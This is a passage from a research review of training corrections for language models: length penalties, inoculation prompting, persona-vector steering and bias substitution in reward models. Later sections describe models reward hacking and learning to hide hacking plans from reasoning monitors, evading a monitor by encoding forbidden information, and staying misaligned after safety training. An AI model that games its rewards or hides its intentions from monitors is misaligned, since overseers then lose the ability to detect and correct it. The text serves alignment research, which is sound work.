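To find the best length, Nohara and colleagues trained many copies of three small models with different length penalties at different strengths. In most cases, accuracy rose with average length, peaked, and then leveled off or fell. The clearest example was a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on the 2024 AIME. Without a penalty, it used over 12,000 tokens per answer and got 19.5% right. With the best ALP setting, it used about 6,600 and got 24.7% right. Programming tests showed the same pattern, so a moderate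 penalty can both save tokens and improve accuracy. But the best strength varied with the method and the model, and a 1.7-billion-parameter model did about as well or slightly better with no penalty.

Nohara and colleagues sampled many answers to each problem and found that the most common answer was correct more often as reasoning got longer, even at lengths where the accuracy of single answers fell. Single answers became less accurate because they differed from the most common one more often.

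Suppose a model that reasons at moderate length gets one problem right 90% of the time and another 30% of the time, usually giving the same wrong answer to the second. Its average accuracy is 60%, and its most common answer is right only on the first problem. With longer reasoning, it gets the problems right 60% and 50% of the time, and its wrong answers vary. Its average accuracy falls to 55%, but its most common answer is now right on both problems. A developer who takes one answer per question may therefore want a stronger length penalty than one who samples many answers and uses the most common one.

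Evidence from programming also suggests that models can often do without some of their reasoning. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of research on AI-written code, cites a study in which modestly reducing the number of reasoning steps often didn't reduce success on standard tasks. Kadam knows of no direct measurement of whether longer reasoning also leads to longer code.

### Whether shorter reasoning is harder to check

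A penalty that shortens a model's reasoning may remove information that people use to check its work. A LessWrong post, *side effects of length penalty in rl*, tested this with Arora and Zanette's penalty on models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. The researchers gave each model multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a professor's opinion. When the hint changed the model's answer, they used another language model to judge whether the reasoning mentioned relying on it.

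The models admitted using the hint more often after training with the penalty, and the increase was larger when their reasoning had shrunk more. Arora and Zanette had reported the opposite, but they had searched for words such as "professor", a method that also counts reasoning that mentions the hint and claims to ignore it. With the strongest penalty, about 59% of the increase remained after accounting for the change in length, and the researchers could not explain this remainder.

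They also found more shortcuts. One task was to count the spelling errors in a text of about 2,500 tokens that contained a single error. The original 4-billion-parameter model checked every word and was right in 94% of 100 attempts, compared with 84% after training with the penalty. In half of its failures after that training, the model judged whole paragraphs at a time and reported no errors. Asking it to work step by step restored the word-by-word check. These results are only moderately strong statistical evidence that accuracy fell, and nobody tested how well people could follow the shorter reasoning. But a word-by-word check gives a reader more to verify than a verdict on a whole paragraph.

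## Supplying an unwanted trait in training so that the model does not learn it

A length penalty changes the score a response receives. Developers can instead change the conditions under which the model trains. Suppose the training data teach a useful skill along with an unwanted trait, such as flattery. Developers can supply the flattery during training, through an instruction in the prompt or a direct change to the model's internal activity. Training then puts less pressure on the model to learn flattery itself. Developers remove the instruction or the change before they deploy the model.

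### Inoculation prompting

*Inoculation prompting* changes the training prompts to include an instruction to show the unwanted trait. The training responses stay the same, and the instruction is removed after training. Two groups tested the idea separately and published papers with the same main title in October 2025.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on solutions to school mathematics problems, rewritten in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary training taught the model both habits. When every training prompt began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered ordinary chat questions in English, often in capitals, although no training example was in capitalized English. When the instruction was about capitals instead, the model learned Spanish but not capitals.

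Tan and colleagues also tested the method against *emergent misalignment*, in which training on narrow bad examples makes a model misbehave much more widely. For example, a model that learns to write insecure code may also start to lie and give dangerous medical advice. They used three datasets: insecure code, reward hacking, and unpopular tastes in art and music. Adding the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training almost eliminated the wider misbehavior on all three. The models still learned the narrow behavior, including writing insecure code, perhaps because the instruction described malice and not the code.

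Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tested four settings in which the data taught a skill and a flaw together. The last column gives the correlation between how strongly an instruction brought out the flaw before training and how well it protected against the flaw when used in training:

| Model | Skill | Flaw | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2 and Mixtral | Programming | Code that passes only the visible test | 0.57 (Mixtral) |
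| Llama 3, 8B | Rating restaurant reviews | Higher ratings for any review that mentions ambiance | 0.90 |
| Gemma, 2B | Finding greatest common divisors | Agreeing with a user who is wrong | 0.57 |
| Qwen 2, 7B | Persuasive replies on Reddit | Harassment | 0.69 |

Every training example in the programming test was a hack, but Qwen 2 still wrote more correct solutions after training with two of the four inoculation prompts than it had before, probably because it still learned code syntax and how to follow instructions. On restaurant reviews, the best prompt recovered most of the accuracy lost to the false pattern. Inoculation prompting worked better overall than ordinary training followed by a safety instruction at test time. Unrelated instructions, such as one not to write C#, gave much less protection.

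Small changes in wording could greatly affect how well an instruction worked. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" protected against sycophancy, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made it much less effective.

### How strong the prompt should be

Wichers and colleagues explain these results with a simple model. It assumes that training brings the trait to the level in the training data whenever the instruction is present. Without the instruction,

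trait after training = trait before training + k × (level in the data − level that the instruction elicits before training),

where k is the share of the change that carries over when the instruction is removed. In 32 measurements on GPT-4.1 mini, k was close to 1, and somewhat lower for large changes.

Suppose a model scores 10 for flattery, the training data score 80, and k is 0.9. An instruction that raises the untrained model's score to 20 leaves a gap of 60, so the trained model scores 10 + 0.9 × 60 = 64. With an instruction that raises it to 70, the trained model scores 19. An instruction that raises it to 90 puts it 10 above the data, so training lowers the model's own flattery score to 1.

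A project member gives a similar explanation in a comment on *Inoculation prompting*, a forum post about this work. The original theory was that the instruction made the rewarded behavior obedient, so the model would not learn to disobey. The commenter now thinks the method works by prompting behavior worse than that in the training data, so training does not strengthen the bad persona.

The formula also predicts when a wanted trait will disappear. Suppose the data teach both playfulness and empathy, and developers want only empathy. If an instruction to be playful also raises empathy from 30 to 75, and the data score 80, little empathy is left to learn. With k at 0.9, the final empathy score is 34.5. Wichers and colleagues found that an instruction to be playful also prevented GPT-4.1 mini from learning empathy. But when the data were brief and playful, and the instruction was to be brief,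 the model kept nearly all the playfulness.

Some results do not fit the formula. None of the instructions brought out any hacking in the untrained Qwen 2 model, which had not learned to follow instructions, yet they still protected it from learning to hack. Giving Mixtral an example of a hack instead of an instruction also protected it, without making it hack beforehand.

Suppressing a flaw may also not teach the right behavior. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* used a version of the common-divisor test rebuilt to rule out shortcuts. An honest answer on this test must correct the user's false claim, and inoculated models rarely did so.

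### Preventative steering

Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced a more direct method, *preventative steering*, in *Persona Vectors* (2025). Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, describe how it works. Developers collect responses that show a trait and responses that show its opposite. They run the model on both sets and average its internal activations, the lists of numbers that it computes at each layer. Subtracting the second average from the first gives a *persona vector*, v. During fine-tuning, the program replaces the activations h at one layer with

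h + ε × v,

where ε sets the strength. It does this at every token and stops once training ends. Fein and colleagues found a direction for length in much the same way, but removed it from a finished reward model instead of adding it during training.

Grant and colleagues compared steering with inoculation prompting by fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on "evil" responses, such as advice on manipulating people. A language model rated the results from 0 to 100 for evil. To make the comparison fair, the researchers also trained on a version of the data in capital letters and chose strengths at which the model still learned about half of this harmless habit:

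| | No protection | Inoculation prompting | Preventative steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evil after moderately evil data | 34.3 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| Evil after strongly evil data | 91.7 | 31.6 | 33.3 |
| Responses in capitals | 99.4% | 54.8% | 50.8% |

Stronger settings of either method protected almost completely, but they also stopped the model from learning to write in capitals.

Steering can affect behavior that has no obvious connection to the trait. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, fine-tuned three models on data containing hallucinations (invented facts) and used preventative steering against that trait. At the highest strength, hallucination scores were still 70% or above. But the share of harmful requests fulfilled fell from 61% to 22% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and from 91% to 6% for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen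 model. The hallucination data had apparently weakened the models' refusals, and steering may have partly restored them.

Steering against sycophancy had smaller and less consistent effects. The share of requests the Llama model fulfilled on the same test rose from 8.2% to 11.9%. General knowledge and coherence hardly changed in any of these experiments, so testing those alone would have missed the effects on safety. Tang and colleagues ran each setting only once, which makes the smaller differences uncertain.

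### Less to learn, or a push in the other direction

Tan and colleagues propose that an inoculation prompt makes the model more likely to show the unwanted trait even before training, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its behavior in all contexts. If this is correct, adding the prompt should reduce the loss, which here measures how badly the model predicts the training text.

Grant and colleagues found that, before training, inoculation prompts lowered the average loss on evil responses from 3.70 without protection to 3.36. But steering at the strength in the table raised the loss to 3.97, about as much as a random vector of the same size did. Weak steering lowered the loss, but protection kept improving at strengths where the loss rose. Making the data less surprising therefore cannot explain all of the protection from steering.

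When steering is strong enough to supply more of the trait than the training data contain, training reduces the model's own contribution. As a simplified example, suppose that matching the training responses requires 3 units of activity along the evil direction and the model produces 1. Without steering, training raises the model's contribution to 3. If steering adds 2 units, the total is already 3, so training leaves the model's contribution at 1. If steering adds 4, the total is 5, and training lowers the model's contribution toward −1.

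Measurements after training show the same pattern. Compared with the original model, the model's own activity along the evil direction was 5.7 higher without protection, 2.2 higher after inoculation prompting, and 7.0 lower after steering. This drop below the original level helps explain why steering can remove a trait that a model already has. When Grant and colleagues continued training an already evil model on strongly evil data, its score ended 61 points lower with steering than without protection, but only 0.7 points lower with inoculation prompting. That test drew from three inoculation prompts. Using a single prompt throughout removed somewhat more of an existing trait, but still much less than steering.

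To test whether the push along the evil direction matters, they changed the training signal without steering. When they forced the part of the signal along that direction to point away from evil, the final score fell from 90.0 to 0.5. When they forced it toward evil while training on harmless data, the score rose from 0 to 97.7. But removing that part of the signal during steering only weakened the protection, raising the score from 23.6 to 43.2, and it made no difference to inoculation prompting. A push along one direction is therefore part of how steering works, but it does not explain inoculation prompting.

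### Traits tied to the training prompt

A rival explanation is that the model does learn the trait but shows it only when the prompt resembles the training prompt. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* (Riché and Warncke, 2026) calls this *conditionalization* and reports that even a fixed, arbitrary training prompt can stop a trait from appearing in other contexts. Wanted traits can weaken for the same reason. Rephrasing the inoculation prompt between examples sometimes restored the wanted traits, but it often made the method much worse at suppressing unwanted ones.

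Grant and colleagues' results partly support this view. Inoculation protected less when they drew from a larger set of prompts, as expected if the model ties the trait to one fixed cue. The average sycophancy score was 5.6 with one prompt and 41.1 with three, compared with 94.1 without inoculation. Changing the system prompt (a general instruction before the conversation) between training and testing also reduced the remaining evil behavior, even with some prompts unrelated to evil.

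An arbitrary cue was usually not enough. In the main tests, random sentences left 97% of the evil in place and neutral instructions left 95%. Tan and colleagues also tried a placebo that closely resembled a successful prompt about flawed code but did not mention the flaw. It gave no protection against emergent misalignment.

Another of their experiments tests more directly whether a prompt's meaning matters. They first taught a Qwen model to answer in German after "You are Alice" and in Spanish after "You are Bob", then fine-tuned it on German answers. When the prompt during fine-tuning was "You are a helpful assistant", the model began to answer in German as Bob too, but when it was "You are Alice", the model continued to answer in Spanish as Bob. When the researchers skipped the first stage, the same "You are Alice" prompt did not keep German from spreading to Bob, so the effect depended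 on the model already associating Alice with German. A similar experiment with capital letters gave a weaker effect.

*Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* provides further evidence that conditionalization is not the whole explanation. In three models with 6.9 billion parameters, inoculation cut emergent misalignment from about 7% to 0.2–0.3%, more than placebo prompts did. Some protection remained even when the prompt was present during testing, whereas a model that had only tied the trait to the prompt should have shown the trait in full. Conditionalization and reduced learning of the trait probably both contribute, in proportions that depend on the training setup.

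### How the trait comes back

Tan and colleagues had already found that some system prompts brought the wider misbehavior back, including one that told the model it wrote *secure* code. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues studied the problem in more detail in *Conditional misalignment* (2026), training GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt. After training, even the prompt "You are a direct, honest assistant" led to misaligned answers. It did not have this effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code.

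In another test, 90 of about 3,100 training examples gave answers that matched Hitler's biography, all in a distinctive format. Without inoculation, the trained model called itself Hitler in 31% of its answers in that format. The researchers trained ten models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When tested without the instruction, seven called themselves Hitler at most 1% of the time. When tested with it, the nine models where inoculation had worked did so close to 100% of the time.

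"When roleplaying, be funny!" also brought the persona back, as did "Never adopt any unexpected characters", which has the opposite meaning. For the same prompt, rates ranged from 0% in some models to 90% in others. A different inoculation prompt, about giving answers typical of a famous person from the 20th century, suppressed the persona in every model. After training with that prompt, only very similar prompts brought the persona back.

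Using an invented word in the inoculation prompt does not stop other prompts from bringing the trait back. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) taught models a new token for a "quarantine" setting and then used it in the inoculation prompts. Ordinary phrases about quarantine still increased misalignment, and prompts that negated the instruction often did too. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that similarity between the model's internal activations helps predict which test prompts will bring the trait back, which might help developers find these prompts.

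Researchers have also changed the training to weaken these links. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) adds clean examples to the inoculated ones, which narrows the range of triggers and preserves wanted traits. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) tests further training that teaches the model to give its normal responses even when the inoculation prompt is present.

### Reward hacking in Anthropic's training

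Researchers first used inoculation prompting when fine-tuning on examples, and have since also used it in reinforcement learning. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a study of models that learned to reward hack in realistic training environments and became misaligned in other ways too. According to Dubiński and colleagues, inoculation prompts reduced this wider misalignment by 75–90%.

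The prompts do not have to stop the hacking during training. One prompt in *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tells the model to hack whenever it can, because this will help developers find weaknesses in their environments. MacDiarmid and colleagues propose that models learn from pretraining text to associate hacking with being misaligned, and that permission to hack breaks this association. *Shallow Beliefs* reports that fine-tuning on synthetic documents did not give the same protection.

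Mallen points out in *Alex Mallen's Shortform* that general prompts worked well in Anthropic's reinforcement learning, whereas Wichers and colleagues needed specific ones for fine-tuning. This matters because developers often do not know which flaw a model will learn. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) found that when one model learned from another's output, a prompt had to name the hidden preference precisely to suppress it.

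Reinforcement learning may need a less precise prompt because the model writes its own training responses with the prompt present, so the prompt is already enough to produce the behavior. Dubiński and colleagues tested this idea by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions. With the training prompt restored, 11.6% of the model's answers to other questions were misaligned if it had trained on its own responses, compared with 21.6% if it had trained on another model's. DeepSeek-V3.1 also benefited from training on its own responses, but Qwen3-32B did not.

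Anthropic's models also reasoned before answering, which may have helped. When DeepSeek-V3.1 learned from responses that included reasoning, its misalignment rate under the training prompt was 3.1%, compared with 18.4% in an earlier test without reasoning. But the rate was 6.3% when it learned from a reasoning model's responses with the reasoning removed, so most of the improvement did not depend on the reasoning text.

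Direct tests on reward hacking have given mixed results. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two Qwen models hacked almost every time during reinforcement learning with an inoculation prompt, but almost never after the prompt was removed. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) cites work by Wong and colleagues that found only partial protection. The same paper notes that Anthropic's risk reports describe using inoculation prompts to train Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview.

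## When a correction moves a flaw or hides it

A correction can work as intended and still leave the policy no better. When a length penalty makes answers shorter, the policy may get undeserved reward in another way, such as by sounding more certain, which is called *bias substitution*. When developers penalize a visible sign of a flaw, such as a written plan to cheat, the policy may drop the sign and keep the flaw.

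### How removing one bias can strengthen another

Lamparth and colleagues trace bias substitution to correlations between features of a response. Suppose that length and expressed confidence both follow a bell curve among the reference policy's responses, each with a standard deviation of 1, and that their correlation is −0.6. Longer answers sound less confident on average, because hedging takes words. The reward model gives 1 undeserved point per standard deviation of length and 0.5 per standard deviation of confidence. Under a KL penalty of strength β, the ideal policy's average confidence shifts by

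(weight on confidence + correlation × weight on length)/β.

At β = 1, this is 0.5 − 0.6 × 1 = −0.1, so confidence hardly changes. The same calculation for length gives 1 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7, so answers get much longer.

Now the developers remove the reward model's entire weight on length. Average length falls to 0.3 below its starting point, but confidence rises by 0.5. The undeserved credit for length had been holding confidence down, because the policy could not write much longer answers without also making them less confident. The weight on confidence stays at 0.5, so a check of the reward model would show that the length bias was gone and the confidence bias was unchanged.

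This is another case in which removing one distortion does harm while a second remains, as in Lipsey and Lancaster's theorem. If the developers kept 0.83 of the weight on length, confidence would stay at its starting level, but answers would still lengthen by 0.53. Removing both weights would solve the problem here only because the example has no other overrated features. Researchers had already found the same problem in image recognition, where training a model to ignore one misleading cue could make it rely more on another.

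### Six possible outcomes

Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction by comparing the policies trained with and without it. They check whether the average true reward changed and whether the average of any other *spurious* feature did. A feature is spurious if the true reward does not depend on it once the other features are known.

To see all the outcomes, add quality to the example as a third feature, also with a standard deviation of 1. The true reward equals quality, the reward model weights quality correctly, and quality has no correlation with confidence. The result of removing the weight on length then depends only on how length correlates with the other two features in the reference policy's responses:

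| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in true reward | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.3 | 0 | +0.3 | Success |
| −0.6 | −0.3 | +0.6 | +0.3 | Contaminated success |
| −0.6 | 0 | +0.6 | 0 | Neutral substitution |
| −0.6 | +0.3 | +0.6 | −0.3 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | +0.3 | 0 | −0.3 | Overcorrection |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No effect beyond length |

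Contaminated success is easy to mistake for success because the policy does improve, but it also becomes more confident for no good reason. Overcorrection can occur because the penalty is too large or because it removes credit that should be given for length. A smaller penalty would help only in the first case.

In the row for harmful substitution, the true reward falls because the policy loses useful length. The extra confidence does not lower the true reward, which by definition does not depend on spurious features. If overconfidence itself makes answers worse, it is not spurious, and a shift toward it does not count as substitution. Lamparth and colleagues accept that their definition therefore misses some cases.

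Changes measured in real models are never exactly zero, so a change within the sampling noise is treated as zero. Because a change in even one feature counts as substitution, tracking many features raises the chance of a false alarm.

### Why audit data cannot separate the outcomes

If the audit responses come from a source other than the reference policy, the same audit data are compatible with every row of the table. All six rows have the same responses, reward model, correction and true rewards. They differ only in the behavior of the reference policy, which the audit data don't measure.

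Lamparth and colleagues use this construction to prove that no score calculated from audit data alone can distinguish success, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection. The result holds even if the true reward is known for every audit response. It also applies to any benchmark that adds prompts, features or harder comparisons, as long as the responses come from a fixed set. Something similar happens in practice when developers use the same published reward model to train different starting models.

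The proof depends on the audit data differing from the reference policy's own responses. If developers sample the audit data from the reference policy and know β, they can weight each response by exp(reward/β) and estimate what the trained policy would write. The estimate becomes unreliable if training favors responses that the reference policy rarely produces, because the sample will contain few or none of them.

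Audit scores can help rule out bad reward models despite an impossibility proof. Lamparth and colleagues cite *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2025), which trained ten reward models with different amounts of label noise and then optimized against each. Accuracy on a standard benchmark had a correlation of 0.75 with the results of best-of-n sampling and 0.61 with those of reinforcement learning. However, reward models with similar accuracy still produced policies of very different quality.

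### What the policy's own responses add

To determine the outcome of a correction, developers train one policy with the correction and one without it, or use each reward model to select the best of many responses. They then compare the two sets of responses on average true reward and on the average of each spurious feature. These averages define the possible outcomes, and Lamparth and colleagues prove that they always identify which one occurred.

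That proof does little more than restate the definitions, and it assumes that developers can measure the true reward and list the spurious features. In practice they have to rely on an independent judge of quality and a limited list of features to track. If length, confidence and sycophancy all stay level, developers can rule out substitution among those three, but the policy may have shifted toward a feature they didn't measure.

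The same comparison works for DPO, because it needs only the two policies, however the developers trained them.

### Corrections that depend on the audit data

Developers often use the same audit data to calculate a correction and to test it, and different audit data can lead to opposite corrections. Lamparth and colleagues simulate a curved reward, where extra length lowers the score of a very short answer but raises the score of a long one. They keep the reward model and reference policy the same and change the average length of the audit answers. When that average matches the reference policy's, the estimated weight on length is +1.0, and subtracting it lowers the true reward by 0.10. When the audit answers are 1.5 standard deviations shorter, the estimated weight is −1.4. Subtracting this negative weight rewards length, which raises the true reward by 0.14.

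Who labeled the data can matter just as much. In one comparison that Lamparth and colleagues cite, a rule that prefers neutral answers to informative ones matched 58.0% of the relevant human choices in one dataset but 40.8% in another. A correction fitted to the first dataset would treat neutrality as something raters like, and one fitted to the second as something they dislike.

### A length penalty that made a model overconfident

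To look for substitution in a real model, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a chat model with 3 billion parameters, on general prompts. They used GRPO with a β of 0.02 and a recent open reward model with 8 billion parameters, and subtracted

λ × number of tokens/100

from every reward. They tried λ = 0, 4 and 8, with four random seeds for each. After 600 training steps, they asked each model 1,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA and had it state the probability that its answer was correct. They also gave it 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of academic knowledge:

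| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Confidence ranks a right answer above a wrong one | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended. At λ = 8, however, the models were also wrong more often and slightly more confident, and their stated confidence was less reliable for telling right answers from wrong ones. Reinforcement learning without the penalty caused none of these problems. MMLU accuracy did not change significantly, so a developer who tested only multiple-choice questions would have missed them.

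Lamparth and colleagues classify the result as harmful substitution. They attribute it to a length penalty that discourages hedging and to reward models that tend to score confident answers higher than hedged ones, even when the hedged answer is correct. Cutting the hedges therefore shortens the answer and raises its score.

The evidence for a harmful side effect is stronger than the evidence for that explanation. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew from 0.24 at λ = 0 to 0.43 at λ = 8, and lower accuracy accounts for 0.15 of that 0.19 increase. Greater confidence does not by itself explain why a model would get more trivia questions wrong. The researchers did not test whether the reward model favored confidence more strongly in the penalized models' responses. They also did not measure whether those models declined to answer more often, which would lower accuracy too, though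 they think this is unlikely.

The penalty of 8 was also large for the flaw it was meant to counter. Without any penalty, training lengthened answers by only 12 tokens, and Fein and colleagues had found that this reward model already underrated long correct solutions in mathematics. A penalty of 4 returned answers to roughly their original length, with side effects at or near the edge of statistical significance. The damage was clear only at a penalty of 8, which made answers 22 tokens shorter than before training. Lamparth and colleagues attribute the weak result at 4 to having only four seeds, but we would also expect a weak result if a penalty does little harm when it roughly matches the flaw and a lot when it is excessive.

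Results varied widely across the four seeds, with a 95% interval for TriviaQA accuracy at λ = 8 of 0.29 to 0.52. The experiment used one policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts, and a single language model graded all the trivia answers.

### Other features that could take over

A policy has many other ways to gain undeserved reward. An independent audit of the same reward model tested 17 features by rewriting responses without changing their length. Ten of the features raised the reward even though a stronger language model judged that they made responses worse. These included triple spaces between words, invented supporting details and a made-up quotation from a named official. The audit tested only the reward model, so a policy would not necessarily learn to exploit all of these features.

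A length penalty could also favor sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues analyzed 14,375 responses from eight language models to Reddit posts in which other users had judged the writer to be at fault. Responses that sided with the writer were about 125 characters shorter than those that did not, after adjusting for the model and the post. When the researchers asked the models for only a verdict, they found no reliable link with length.

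In the training experiment, sycophancy, measured by how often a model abandoned a correct answer after the user questioned it, did not change significantly. The original model already did this 65% of the time, and the trained models did so 58%, 65% and 60% of the time as the penalty rose. A correlation between two features is therefore a reason to measure the second, but it does not guarantee that training will shift toward it.

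Miao and colleagues (2025) trained three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters with the kind of length penalty that Singhal and colleagues had used. The win rate still fell late in training, and the remaining reward hacking took the form of overly cautious refusals. They gave examples of these refusals but did not compare refusal rates with those of an unpenalized policy, so the penalty may not have caused them.

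### Re-tests of two published corrections

Lamparth and colleagues also re-tested two of the length corrections for chat models by applying both to five reward models and using each model to pick the best of many responses. One correction, from Huang, Qiu and colleagues, subtracts a fitted curve of score against length. The other, from Fein and colleagues, removes a length direction inside the reward model.

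On the instructions in AlpacaEval, the calibration reduced the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037 when all responses were pooled. But training compares only responses to the same prompt, and among those, all four recent reward models now favored short answers, with three showing a stronger length bias than before the calibration. On school mathematics problems, all five reward models favored long answers after the calibration, and in the four recent ones the correlation was larger than before.

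An invented example shows how this can happen. One prompt calls for a short answer and another for a long one, and the reward model scores two responses to each:

| | Short-answer prompt, 100 words | Short-answer prompt, 200 words | Long-answer prompt, 300 words | Long-answer prompt, 400 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original score | 3 | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| Corrected score | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 |

Across the four responses, the original score rises by 1 point per 100 words on average, so the correction subtracts 1 point per 100 words. This brings the correlation between score and length to zero. But for each prompt, the longer response originally scored 1 point less than the shorter one, and after the correction it scores 2 points less. The overall trend came from the difference between the prompts, which has no effect on training. Training is affected by the bias against longer responses to the same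 prompt, and the correction doubled it.

The calibration had mixed effects on the selected responses. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval fell for two reward models and rose for two others, and accuracy on the mathematics problems fell by 3.6 points for one. Lamparth and colleagues did not track other features in this test, so the failures could be overcorrection or substitution. They used one untuned setting for every reward model, as Huang, Qiu and colleagues had done, and tuning it might have avoided some of the losses.

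Fein and colleagues' method did better. On AlpacaEval, it moved the correlation among responses to the same prompt toward zero for all five reward models, and the selected responses improved for four of them. Fein and Lamparth co-wrote both papers, so an independent comparison would be useful. The result does fit how the methods work, since the direction comes from long and short answers to the same prompt, whereas the calibration fits its curve across all prompts.

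### What 30 published works measured

Few researchers have looked for bias substitution. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) notes that the best-known corrections each target a single bias, which researchers must first identify. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 works on correcting biases in preference learning and sorted them by the evidence they offered:

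| Evidence | Works |
|---|---|
| True reward fell in at least one setting | 5 |
| The trained policy's true reward rose, but nobody tracked a stated list of other spurious features | 12 |
| Nobody measured the change in the trained policy's true reward | 13 |

For two of the five works in the first row, the fall appeared only in the re-tests by Lamparth and colleagues. None of the 30 measured the trained policy's expressed confidence, although a length penalty is likely to affect it.

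The survey does not show that the corrections failed. The outcome in the second row could still be success, contaminated success or, if the judge of quality was unreliable, harmful substitution. The 12 policies improved by the measure their developers chose, and a developer may reasonably accept a contaminated success. The risk grows when developers correct one bias after another, because a bias that one round strengthens without anyone noticing carries over into the next.

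### Penalties on written reasoning

Substitution can be detected by measuring the right feature of the policy's responses. But if developers detect a flaw through some sign of it and then penalize that sign, the policy can learn to remove the sign while keeping the flaw.

Reasoning models often write down what they intend to do before they do it, and this may include a plan to make a software test pass without solving the problem. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI had a second language model read this reasoning and flag plans to cheat. This caught much more cheating than examining the model's actions alone. They then trained the model with a lower reward whenever its reasoning was flagged. The penalty reduced cheating somewhat at first, but with more training the model learned to cheat without revealing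 its intention, and the second model no longer caught it.

The formula for the ideal policy under a KL penalty shows why both results can occur. Suppose a reference policy solves a task honestly 80% of the time, announces a hack and carries it out 18% of the time, and hacks without mentioning it 2% of the time. An honest attempt earns 0.5 points on average, and a hack earns 1. The penalty for mentioning a hack is 1 point:

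| | β = 0.2, no penalty | β = 0.2, penalty | β = 0.1, no penalty | β = 0.1, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 25% | 76% | 3% | 21% |
| Announced hack | 68% | 1% | 88% | 0% |
| Silent hack | 8% | 23% | 10% | 79% |

At β = 0.2, penalizing announced hacks cuts hacking from 75% to 24%. But silent hacks triple, and a monitor that reads the reasoning would catch only about one hack in seventeen. The penalty doesn't apply to silent hacks, so they still earn half a point more than an honest attempt. When the KL penalty is weaker, training exploits that difference more fully, and the policy hacks 79% of the time and almost never mentions it.

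Penalizing the hack itself would lower the reward whether or not the model announced the hack in its written reasoning. Developers often cannot do this, because the check that determines the reward is the one that failed to detect the hack. This makes the written reasoning valuable, because it can reveal hacks that the check accepts.

### Google's analysis of a small training run

Google observed a similar effect by accident. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a run in which a penalty meant for shortcuts had also reached the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details. The run was small and not part of any production model. Over the course of training, the researchers found these changes:

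| | Change |
|---|---|
| Hacking-related terms in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of solutions associated with hacking | Up 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

The model's solutions suggested that hacking had increased, although anyone judging the run by its reasoning would have concluded that hacking had fallen by more than half. If the number of hacks rose by the same 26% as the features associated with them, every 100 hacks at the start became 126 by the end. Hacks the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned fell only from about 89 to 80. The much larger fall in hacking-related terms suggests that the model also wrote less about the hacks it still mentioned.

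Google compared this run with a similar one in which the grader could not see the reasoning. In that second run, the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end of training as at the beginning. This is evidence that the penalty on the reasoning caused the fall in mentions. It is weaker evidence that the penalty caused the rise in hacking, because a model trained on a flawed check may hack more over time even without a penalty.

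Most hacks still appeared in the reasoning at the end of the run, so the penalty had made monitoring less reliable but not useless. A model's ability to hide its intentions may depend on how well it can control what it writes while reasoning. According to Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, Gemini models have more of this control than OpenAI's models, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had more than any current model. The small run cannot explain that difference, because it did not contribute to any production model.

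Google noticed the problem because it examined the solutions separately from the reasoning. Counting only hacking-related terms in the policy's own responses before and after training would not have been enough, because the penalty had acted directly on those terms. Another way to find a hidden flaw is to change its suspected cause and see whether the behavior changes. In a case from *MONA* (2025) that Lamparth and colleagues cite, a model kept using information it was not supposed to use by encoding it in a form the monitor did not recognize. The researchers exposed this by changing the information and checking whether the model's output changed.

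A flaw can also stay hidden because developers look for it only where they trained against it. Lamparth and colleagues cite MacDiarmid and colleagues' Anthropic study of reward hacking, in which safety training made a misaligned model behave well on prompts like those in the training. The model remained misaligned on tasks it carried out as an agent.

Google now avoids penalizing what its models write in their reasoning, and Baker and colleagues recommend against putting strong training pressure on it. Developers who follow this advice give up a training signal that can reduce hacking at first, but they can still use the reasoning to find hacks that the automatic check accepts.

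## How several offsets interact and how they are tested

Developers rarely use only one offset. A single training run may combine several reward signals with a KL penalty and a length penalty, and each can change what the others do. Testing each one separately can therefore give a misleading picture of how they work together.

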